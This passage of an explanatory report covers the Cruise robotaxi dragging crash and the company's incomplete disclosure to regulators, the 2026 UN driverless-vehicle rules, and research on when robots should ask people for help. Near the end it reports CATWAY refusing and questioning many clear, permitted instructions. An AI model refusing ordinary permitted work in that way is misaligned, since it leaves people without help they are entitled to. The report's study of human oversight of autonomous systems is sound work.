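If the rule had been "stay where you are" after any contact with a possible person, the robotaxi would still have hit the woman and run over her with its front wheel. Firefighters would still have had to free her, but the car would not have dragged her. This simpler rule needs only two estimates, whether a collision has happened and whether it might involve a person, and the software got both right.

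Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be under the car. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also identifies waiting for remote confirmation as a way the dragging could have been avoided. Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

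Staying put can also be dangerous, for instance if the car has stopped on a tram line or with a wheel on someone's leg. A person therefore needs to be able to move the car once they understand the situation. The Simplex architecture more strictly requires the backup controller to be safe in every state in which it takes over. Pulling over doesn't meet this requirement when someone is under the car, and Cruise's software had no reliable way to detect that.

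### What remote staff and regulators knew

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona. According to Koopman's combined timeline, they connected within five seconds of the impact, when the robotaxi was already pulling over. One later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". No one could have intervened during the twentieth of a second in which the car stood still, so the design had remote staff supervising the decision to pull over when it needed approval before the car moved.

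A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors did. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was. Cruise's incident team initially rated the crash as minor and raised the rating to the highest level two hours after the impact.

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had received this information before Cruise met government officials that day. Cruise's staff planned to show a video and answer questions about it, but connection problems disrupted several of the calls. The staff did not mention the dragging to NHTSA or to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). City officials, who saw the video without interruption,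 noticed the second movement and asked about it.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the car's behaviour and the failure to disclose it. Penalties followed:

- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports.
- The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, reached a settlement of $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.
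- Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, as described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. In the later criminal case, Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24 per cent of its staff.

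These events show a limit to one advantage of written rules, which is that people can read them. Cruise's engineers could read the collision protocol, but regulators could not ask why it had moved the car until they knew that the car had moved.

### The recall and later faults

Cruise's staff had identified the rule by the morning after the crash, when notes described pulling over as the "design response" to a minor collision. Early that afternoon, engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

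Cruise took longer to work out when the same thing could happen again. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a three-week review of past driving data, along with extensive simulations. On 26 October, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and paused its driverless fleet. On 2 November, a month after the crash, it filed a recall of all 950 units running the driverless software.

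Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. If Cruise's estimate of how often such collisions happen is right, the chance of at least one over that distance was about 5 to 39 per cent. Road testing alone could therefore easily have missed the fault, even though it was in a rule that engineers could read.

To fix the problem, Cruise updated the subsystem that detects collisions and chooses the response. It reported that an updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October, but did not specify which function it had changed. A more cautious rule for choosing the response would have depended less on the estimated location, but better detection would not have reduced that dependence.

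The November 2023 recall is good evidence that engineers can trace an explicit rule and write a replacement for a whole fleet within weeks. It is weaker evidence that the fleet becomes safe, because a repair may cover only the case that exposed the fault. Cruise had already issued a recall after one of its cars hit a bus in March 2023. *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023) describes that fault as an error in predicting how articulated vehicles move. A third recall, in August 2024, addressed unexpected braking when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind (*Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024). Fixing any one of these faults would not have fixed the others. The November recall also addressed only what the car did after a collision, not its failure to anticipate that the Nissan's collision could put the woman in its path.

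A more general rule repairs more cases. A correction for people lying low in front of the bumper covers little else. A rule that the car must wait for human approval after any contact with a possible person also covers crashes nobody has imagined, but it causes unnecessary interventions when the car has only brushed against a shopping bag.

Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars first, and planned to add it to the driverless fleet before restarting driverless operations. It resumed supervised driving on 14 May 2024, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024). That December, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi programme, citing growing competition and the time and resources needed to expand the programme. By then GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*.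 NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that no version of Cruise's driving software was operating on public roads when the agency closed its investigation in January 2025. There is therefore little evidence of how the repaired software would have handled a different crash.

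## What the 2026 UN rules on automated driving fix and leave open

Cruise decided for itself what its cars should do after a collision. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. The rules specify when a car must stop but leave much of the rest to manufacturers.

WP.29 adopted two instruments with parallel requirements, because countries belong to two different treaties:

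- **UN Regulation No. 185** comes under a 1958 agreement. It binds the governments that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals of vehicles.
- **Global Technical Regulation No. 26** comes under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. It has no direct legal effect. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country should start a process to bring some or all of it into national law, or explain in writing why it can't.

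A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force around the end of January 2027. The notice contradicts UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which said the regulation would take effect in roughly a month.

Both instruments cover systems that do all the driving while they are active. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised) are outside their scope, because the driver remains responsible.

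### Boundaries that the manufacturer declares

The manufacturer declares the operational design domain and must provide evidence that the car is safe within it. A regulator checks the declared domain.

The rules do not yet include a standard vocabulary for describing a domain. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulatory documents, reports that the UN drafting group put this on its list of future work. The wording affects what an assessor can test. If a company declares "up to 2 mm of rain an hour" rather than "light rain", the assessor has a specific limit to test at.

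Draft guidance on the rules covers dependencies between conditions. A car might be able to drive at 100 km/h on a dry road but only 60 km/h on a wet one, so separate limits for speed and rain would not describe its domain correctly. The guidance also lets assessors run tests inside the domain, at its edge or outside it. Tests outside the domain show whether the car notices that it has left.

Traffic law, written by legislators, also limits what the car may do. The car must obey it without unreasonably disrupting traffic. The draft guidance does not count joining a motorway from a slip road as a disruption, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed.

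### A handover written in seconds

The earlier UN Regulation 157 set numerical rules for transitions. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself along a motorway while a person in the driver's seat stays available to take over. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, limited the system to 60 km/h.

Suppose a car is travelling at that speed when its system reaches a situation it can't handle and issues a "transition demand", a visual signal combined with a sound or vibration. The table shows the fastest sequence the regulation normally allows if the driver does nothing, assuming the car holds its speed until it brakes.

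| Time after the demand | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Asks the driver to take over and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration or another physical cue | 67 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lights and starts to brake | 167 m |
| About 14 s | Comes to a standstill | 201 m |

The last row assumes braking at 4 m/s², the most the system should normally aim for in this manoeuvre. The driver can end the sequence at any point by taking over the steering. After a severe fault, the car may skip the wait and begin stopping immediately.

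When the car knows in advance that its domain will end, for example at a motorway exit, it has to ask early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. At speed *v*, it must therefore issue the demand at least

*D* = 10*v* + *v*²/(2 × 4)

metres before the end. That is 201 m at 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, at which the distance is about 524 m. The calculation resembles the one a Simplex monitor makes.

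Regulation 157 also specifies how the car decides whether the driver is available. The car needs at least two separate signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the previous 30 seconds. Without them it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, it issues the demand immediately.

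The rules also set some of the driving policy in numbers. At 60 km/h, the car must normally stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 m, behind the vehicle in front. The rules also say that if the car stops because nobody took over, it may not move off again without manual input.

### The same handover under the new rules

The 2026 rules specify who may take over from the automated system. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary that paraphrases the adopted text, explains that a "fallback user" must be inside the vehicle, so someone in a remote centre can't fill this role. The user must also be correctly seated and able to drive, and must be in contact with the steering control before the system finishes deactivating.

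The timing of handovers is less settled. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, proposed a series of corrections, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. One concerns the text's lack of a clear definition of when a handover started by the system begins. For example, a car might display "prepare to take over" and formally request the handover 20 seconds later. If the user has 10 seconds to respond, the car might begin to stop 10 or 30 seconds after the first message, depending on which message starts the response period. Under the proposed correction, advance notice would not start it.

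Their other proposals deal with what happens next:

- If the user isn't suitably engaged when the available time runs out, the car must cancel the handover and stop. If the user asked for the handover, it may go back to driving itself.
- The car must hand over the controls gradually, and may take back more control if its response becomes unsafe.
- When the handover begins, the car must suspend any entertainment that it allowed only because it was driving itself.

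Regulation 157 set a minimum of 10 seconds for the first of these. The proposal refers instead to "the time available for transition", which can vary with the situation. This makes sense for rules that cover both motorways and city streets, since 10 seconds may be generous in a traffic jam and too long when a lane is about to end. But an outsider can no longer tell whether a car complied just by timing the transition.

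The new rules' term for the stopped state is "mitigated risk condition". According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the requirements set out when a car must reach this condition but not how it gets there or where it stops. Under the guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and it could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space.

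Those places carry very different risks, and the drafters have not agreed on how to treat them. SAE, the engineering body that defines the industry's standard terms for automated driving, proposed guidance that a car must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving its domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that SAE would apply this whether or not the system relies on a fallback user. SAE also noted a gap in the reporting duties. A manufacturer has to report a car that fails to reach the stopped state, but according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the text doesn't require a report when the car stops in an unsafe place, or define what an unsafe place is. On that reading, a car that stops on a tram line has completed its fallback, although any resulting collision would fall under the rules on monitoring.

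China's rules specify more of this part. GlobalAutoRegs describes a mandatory national standard, published in July 2026, that requires a "Level 3" car to be able to change lanes as part of its stopping manoeuvre if the user fails to take over. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### The safety case

Neither instrument prescribes a driving policy. A manufacturer can use hand-written code, a single trained network or a combination, as long as it can show that the result doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. It does this in a *safety case*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

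A safety case starts with a broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until evidence can support each. For a driverless shuttle, the broad claim might be that it poses no unreasonable risk on its declared routes, and a narrower one might be that it stops for pedestrians in the rain. The evidence for that could be 50,000 simulated crossings, 200 runs on a wet test track and a month of supervised driving. The simulated crossings are good evidence only if the simulator accurately represents wet roads and rain on a lens, so the rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual tests are credible.

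This structure lets a reviewer challenge one step at a time. If the track tests used only adult-sized dummies, the reviewer can reject the claim about pedestrians without understanding the network that controls the brakes.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this driver as "competent and careful" and treats the standard as a general concept. Manufacturers would choose how to apply it and justify their choice, with no method presumed better than another. One company could compare crash rates while another modeled the reactions of an attentive driver, and they could reach different conclusions about the same car. The Cruise taxi, for example, might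 have matched a typical driver before the impact but not after it.

### Why regulators moved away from fixed tests

Regulation 157 could set numerical requirements because a car that stays in one motorway lane meets a limited range of events, and regulators can write a test for most of them. The 2026 rules also cover city streets, where no set of tests could cover enough of the possible events. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the new rules rely more on company processes, safety cases and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

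Fixed tests also provide little evidence about rare failures. A car that fails in 3 per cent of situations has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests. If the tests are public, the result is even less informative, because engineers can train a network on those exact scenarios.

A fault as rare as Cruise's is much more likely to appear in a large fleet than on a test track, so the new rules continue to apply after approval. Manufacturers have to monitor their cars on the road, report safety problems and fit a data recorder. They also need an audited *safety management system*, the company's procedures for finding and fixing hazards throughout the driving system's life.

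Regulators also want earlier signs of danger, because waiting to learn from crashes is slow and harmful. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission presentation reporting tests of two such indicators on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These results are promising, but an automated car may behave differently from a human driver before a crash.

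### How much the manufacturer decides

These rules leave much to the company seeking approval, which declares the domain, chooses how to model a competent driver, designs most of the tests and collects the data from the road. The company also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Two assessors should agree on whether a system meets a 10-second limit, but they may disagree about whether an argument is convincing.

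Parts of the record support this concern. The United Kingdom found that Regulation 185 has no specific provision for assessing some of its requirements. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on testing the fallback. The proposal dropped references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing that number, and the manufacturer would instead explain its choice of scenarios. Separate guidance does encourage companies to justify how many participants they use, and says that tests with users should not rely only on engineers.

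The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules with reservations. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology". He also warned against underestimating the demands on people who have to supervise these systems.

The approval authority, rather than the manufacturer, has the final say, and it can refuse, suspend or withdraw approval. Someone independent has to review the manufacturer's safety case, and assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. If the car crashes during testing before approval, the manufacturer has to find the root cause and, if its system contributed, show that it has dealt with the problem. A fixed test also has a weakness, because a company that passes it has no further duty to look for dangers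 the test left out.

This is a good answer where an authority has the staff and access to challenge a company's evidence. It is weaker in countries that don't approve vehicles before sale, and it depends on companies reporting honestly, which Cruise did not do.

Learned policies are harder to assess. Japan has asked the drafting group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to interpret and reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands has suggested auditing how companies manage their data, training and updates, so that companies that retrain often would not need a new approval for each updated model. But an audit of procedures would catch the side effects of retraining only if those procedures included thorough retesting.

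The drafting group will now work on amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the target for intermediate drafts is January 2028 and the deadline for final ones is January 2029. The first version did not address some subjects, including remote assistance.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a broader approach to human control. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. They should also be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. The article sets no response times, and Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars approved under EU vehicle law, but the Act requires the EU to take such requirements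 into account when it writes future vehicle rules. As passed in 2024, the Act applied Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the date that binds a company depends on the latest consolidated text.

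## Robots that calculate when to ask for help

Under the UN rules, a car has to request a handover when it can't continue, but its makers decide how it detects this. Some research robots calculate when to ask for help, using their own uncertainty or a person's past responses. They do this within limits set by people, such as an acceptable error rate or a list of permitted levels of autonomy.

### Calibrating a language model's confidence

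Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method developed at Princeton University and Google DeepMind that is meant to make the robot ask which bowl the person means.

A large language model proposes four possible next steps, A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. The method scores single letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length.

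Language models are often too confident, so KnowNo doesn't take these probabilities at face value. It uses a statistical method called *conformal prediction* to set a cut-off from past tasks:

1. Researchers collect *N* example tasks and label the correct option in each.
2. For each task, the software calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
3. A person chooses an acceptable error rate, *ε*.
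4. The software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. This score is called *q̂*.
5. In a new task, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q̂*.

If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

With nine example tasks and an error limit of 20 per cent, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the eighth-smallest score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 0.3.

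| Probabilities of the options | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 2 | Asks |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1 | Acts |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 0 | Asks |

If the new task comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth when added to the other nine. In eight of those ten positions it is no higher than *q̂*, so the robot keeps the correct option at least 80 per cent of the time.

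This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model produces high scores during calibration, which lowers the cut-off, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often.

### What the guarantee covers

Keeping the correct option leads to success only if the person picks it when asked and the robot can carry it out. Ren and colleagues prove that, under those conditions, the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of its tasks, including those it had help with.

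The error limit therefore covers all tasks, including those where the robot asks for help, so its error rate when acting alone can be higher. Suppose a robot with a 20 per cent limit handles 100 tasks, asks for help in 60 and gets all of those right. It could fail in 20 of the other 40 and still meet the limit, even though it would be wrong half the time when it acted alone.

A small set of examples can also be unrepresentative. With only nine examples, there is about a 7 per cent chance that the cut-off will keep the correct option less than 60 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and made the cut-off slightly more cautious, so that the guarantee would hold for 99 per cent of the calibration sets they might have drawn. Labelling the examples took 1.5 to 4 hours.

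The hardest assumption to meet is that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. Even a single job with several steps can violate it, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole sequence as one example and score it by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) still calls this kind of assumption less plausible for sequential tasks.

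### The 2023 robot experiments

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on physical robots with PaLM 2, a now-obsolete Google language model. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen. The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a fixed level. They tuned the simpler method to produce correct plans about as often as KnowNo.

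| | Sorting toy food | Office kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans with KnowNo | 76% | 87% |
| Completed tasks with KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
| Completed tasks without any help | 38% | 51% |
| Requests for help with KnowNo | 58% of steps | 67% of tasks |
| Requests for help with the simpler method | 72% of steps | 81% of tasks |

KnowNo reached its planning targets with fewer requests for help than the simpler method, but the robots still depended heavily on people. The arm asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of its trials. The guarantee also assumes that the robot can execute its plan, and the kitchen robot completed noticeably fewer tasks than it planned correctly.

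In a test without a physical robot, Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which tended to choose options D and E regardless of their content. The share of correct plans stayed at 87 per cent, but the rate of requests for help rose from 67 to 86 per cent. This supports the claim that KnowNo compensates for a worse model by asking for help more often.

### Harder instructions and unreliable skills

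An outside test gave less encouraging results. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva et al., 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. In one pair, both instructions tell the robot to make coffee, but only one specifies the ceramic mug rather than the glass one. A good robot should ask which mug to use when the instruction doesn't specify it, but not whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad.

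The researchers tested KnowNo and two related methods with GPT-4 and three weaker models. The simulated robots typically asked for help either every time or never, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. Most methods rarely asked, probably because the models gave one option a much higher probability than the rest. In most cases, simply prompting the model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" identified the intended action more accurately.

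The likely reason for this result is that the models' probabilities contained little information about which of the harder instructions were ambiguous. Conformal prediction can't make a confidence score more informative, since it only sets a cut-off for the score. Unfamiliar tasks don't explain the result, because Ivanova and colleagues recalibrated each method on 100 of the new tasks. They also repeated an original KnowNo experiment on its simpler instructions and got results similar to those of 2023, with 79 per cent success and requests for help in 80 per cent of tasks.

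Later work tries to improve the score. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, also drop the assumption that the robot can execute any plan. Their robot samples ten possible movements from its learned policy, and a second learned model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words. To estimate the probability that each is what the person wants, it first lists what the person might mean. For example, if the instruction is to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", it considers that the person could be left-handed or right-handed.

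The list of options always includes "none of the above". If conformal prediction leaves one movement, the robot carries it out. If it leaves several options, the robot asks a question. If it leaves only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over the controls and later learns from the corrections.

In one experiment, the robot had to put a cup into one of two bins. Without calibration, it acted wrongly on 8 of 20 ambiguous instructions. With calibration and the ability to ask questions, it acted wrongly on 2, completed 13 and correctly asked for help with the other 5. After learning from human corrections, it completed 16 but acted wrongly on 4. Twenty trials are too few to show that learning made the robot overconfident, but the result illustrates why Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each round of learning.

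Their guarantee still assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses complete attempts at a task, rather than single steps, to calibrate the threshold for asking for help. An attempt counts as a success only if the robot finishes the task, so the measured risk includes errors that build up over several steps.

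### The cost of a question

Asking for help more often prevents mistakes but uses up time the robot was supposed to save. KnowNo's error limit controls this balance only indirectly, because every error counts the same, whether the robot puts a metal bowl in the microwave or chooses the wrong mug.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) replaces the error limit with a table of costs that the operator fills in. The robot can also refuse an instruction, which isn't a separate choice in KnowNo.

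| | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The software estimates the probability of each type of instruction and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability *p* and otherwise unsafe. Carrying it out has an expected cost of 20(1 − *p*), and asking has an expected cost of *p* + 2(1 − *p*). Carrying it out has the lower expected cost only if *p* is above 18/19, or about 95 per cent. Doubling the cost of asking lowers the cut-off to 8/9, or about 89 per cent, and the operator can do this without retraining the model.

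Derner tested CATWAY on written instructions with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. CATWAY estimates the probabilities by asking the model to classify the instruction ten times and to rate how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.40 for a conformal rule modelled on KnowNo's. Neither method carried out any of the 142 unsafe instructions, and CATWAY still carried out none of them after a scripted person insisted on the original request.

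This caution led to many unnecessary questions and refusals. CATWAY carried out 72 per cent of the clear household instructions, whereas the same models carried out 92 per cent when they simply chose between acting, asking and refusing. CATWAY still had a far lower total penalty under the penalties Derner set, but its advantage would be smaller for an operator who minded interruptions more. Derner also chose the range of designs to compare after seeing test results, so CATWAY's advantage on household tasks may be somewhat overstated.

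The tests also show that a robot can easily end up always asking for help. All ten classifications agreed for 74 to 98 per cent of the calibration instructions, depending on the model. In two of the six set-ups, a version that relied only on these classifications never carried out a clear instruction, because even unanimous agreement fell short of the cut-off.

### Learning from approvals and overrides

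Instead of estimating its uncertainty about each instruction, a robot can learn from how people respond to its actions. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a robot that can operate at four levels:

| Level | The person's role | Feedback the robot receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Performs the action or controls the robot | None |
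| 1: Verified | Approves or rejects the action beforehand | Approval or rejection |
| 2: Supervised | Watches and can take over | An override or no override |
| 3: Unsupervised | None | None |

At level 1 the person is a gatekeeper, and at level 2 a supervisor. People also write an *autonomy profile*, which lists the permitted levels for each action in each situation. A delivery robot might start with levels 0 and 1 at closed doors and level 3 on an empty path. A self-driving car may need approval before it enters the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Once it is there, waiting for an answer would be dangerous, so the profile permits only manual control or supervised driving.

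Within the profile, the robot chooses the action and level with the lowest expected total cost, including the person's time, so it has to predict how the person will respond. Suppose a request for approval costs 3 units and having a person open a door costs 10. If the robot expects approval with probability *p*, and a person has to open the door after a rejection, asking first costs 3 + 10(1 − *p*), which is less than 10 when *p* is above 0.3. Once enough rejections at a certain kind of door have lowered the robot's estimate of *p* below 0.3, it stops asking for approval there and asks someone to open the door instead.

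If a level outside the profile might be more efficient, the robot can ask for permission to try it. Basich and colleagues call this *gated exploration*, and it prevents the robot from extending its profile without permission.

They tested the method with a simulated delivery robot on a university campus. In one experiment it repeated the same delivery, and its use of the four levels changed as it learned:

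| Share of actions | At the start | After 25 deliveries | After 100 deliveries | After 150 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (no autonomy) | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Level 1 (verified) | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 2 (supervised) | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 3 (unsupervised) | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

After about 275 responses from a simulated person, the robot was using the most efficient suitable level in nearly every situation it could still encounter. With random destinations, it needed about 375 responses to do almost as well across the whole campus. A simulated car learning to pass obstacles used the most efficient suitable level in almost 90 per cent of situations after fewer than 60 responses. It had rarely or never met the others.

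These are good results for learning a person's preferences, but they aren't evidence of safety, because the robot learns what the person will allow. If the person wrongly believes that the robot can handle a busy crossing, the robot will learn to cross without supervision. Basich and colleagues also assume that the person responds consistently.

A person's consistent responses can look random if they depend on something the robot doesn't consider. In a follow-up, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), the robot initially considers only traffic at crossings, while the person also considers visibility. When the robot can't predict the person's responses, it searches its unused sensor data for the feature that best explains them and adds that feature if it improves predictions.

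With random destinations, the improved robot learned to use the best level almost everywhere, while the original barely got better. With one fixed route, even the improved robot never learned that visibility mattered, because it used only one crossing and had no variation to learn from.

### Who can widen the machine's freedom

With KnowNo, only people can change the error limit, and they have to supply the examples for any new calibration. A competence-aware robot can propose more autonomy for itself, but a person has to agree. *The Digital Apprentice* also requires evidence, and makes it easier to lose autonomy than to gain it.

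Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose this scheme for software agents that do professional work. An agent starts by observing. For each skill, it can then advance to private drafts, to drafts that a person approves before they take effect, and finally to independent work. Promotion beyond private drafts requires all of the following:

- People correct the agent's output less often than they did three review periods earlier.
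- The correction rate is below a fixed limit.
- Enough of the output passes a quality test, if a validated one exists.
- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

The agent is demoted automatically if corrections become too frequent or if the current work becomes too unfamiliar by the software's measure. It then has to meet all the conditions again, including getting a new authorisation. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because a mistaken demotion usually wastes some time, while a mistaken promotion can cause harm. Taken literally, however, the first condition would block an agent that needed no corrections in either period, since its record couldn't improve.

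| | Limit set by people | What the machine works out | Who can widen its freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | Error rate | When too many options, or none, are plausible | People, by changing the limit or recalibrating |
| Competence-aware system | Permitted levels for each situation | The cheapest permitted level | A person, when the robot asks |
| *The Digital Apprentice* | Conditions for promotion and demotion | Whether the evidence meets them | A person, once the evidence is sufficient |

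Human permission is a weak safeguard if the person has stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja point out that a low correction rate may mean that the agent is competent or that its reviewer no longer checks carefully. They recommend monitoring reviewers with periodic planted checks. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated requests for approval can burden users. They add that an agent should stay within the limits its user has chosen, even as it gains autonomy. Shlomo Zilberstein co-wrote this paper and both papers on competence-aware systems.

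There is little evidence so far about how well the scheme works. In a small experiment with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, a language model rated the agent's work. The average rating fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when the topics changed and recovered when the software switched methods. The experiment tested the quality monitoring but did not test the rules for promotion and demotion.

### Confident mistakes in unfamiliar situations

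All of these methods can fail when a machine is wrong but has no sign that anything is unusual. Suppose the robot with the 0.3 cut-off moves to a new kitchen, where the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to putting the metal bowl in the microwave. Only one option passes the cut-off, so the robot acts without asking for help. KnowNo doesn't check whether the new kitchen resembles the ones in its calibration tasks.

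*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) finds that changing the settings a model uses to generate answers can invalidate the calibration even when the tasks stay the same.

A competence-aware robot has a similar problem. If it has learned to use a crossing unsupervised and a hedge later grows across its view, it may keep using the crossing without asking for help. At level 3 nobody gives it feedback, so it has no rejections or overrides to learn from. The Digital Apprentice's automatic demotion is meant to catch such changes, but it depends on software that recognises unfamiliar work or on people who still check the results.

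Agents built on language models often fail to notice that they need help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), leading agents passed 75 to 89 per cent of tasks when they had all the information they needed, but only 4 to 24 per cent when some was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. A smaller model improved when it was trained with a reward for asking relevant questions, and not too many, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task. But a model that learns when to ask, like a coding agent that decides when to pause, has no guarantee comparable to KnowNo's.

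Performance doesn't always collapse when the guarantee is lost. Derner calibrated CATWAY and the conformal rule on household instructions, then tested both unchanged on a factory robot and an indoor delivery robot. Their average costs were almost identical, at 0.052 and 0.053, and neither method carried out an unsafe instruction. On a separate set of smart-home instructions, the conformal rule had a slightly lower average cost. These results are encouraging, but the instructions were all written text with a complete list of the objects present, and a physical robot might miss an object. The cup experiment by Yuan and colleagues doesn't test unfamiliar requests, since its test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions.

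One remedy is to recalibrate for the conditions the machine observes. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) does this for motion planning. The software measures a quantity such as traffic density, generates synthetic data to match, and calibrates on that data, with a margin for errors in it. This helps only if designers know which quantity to measure.

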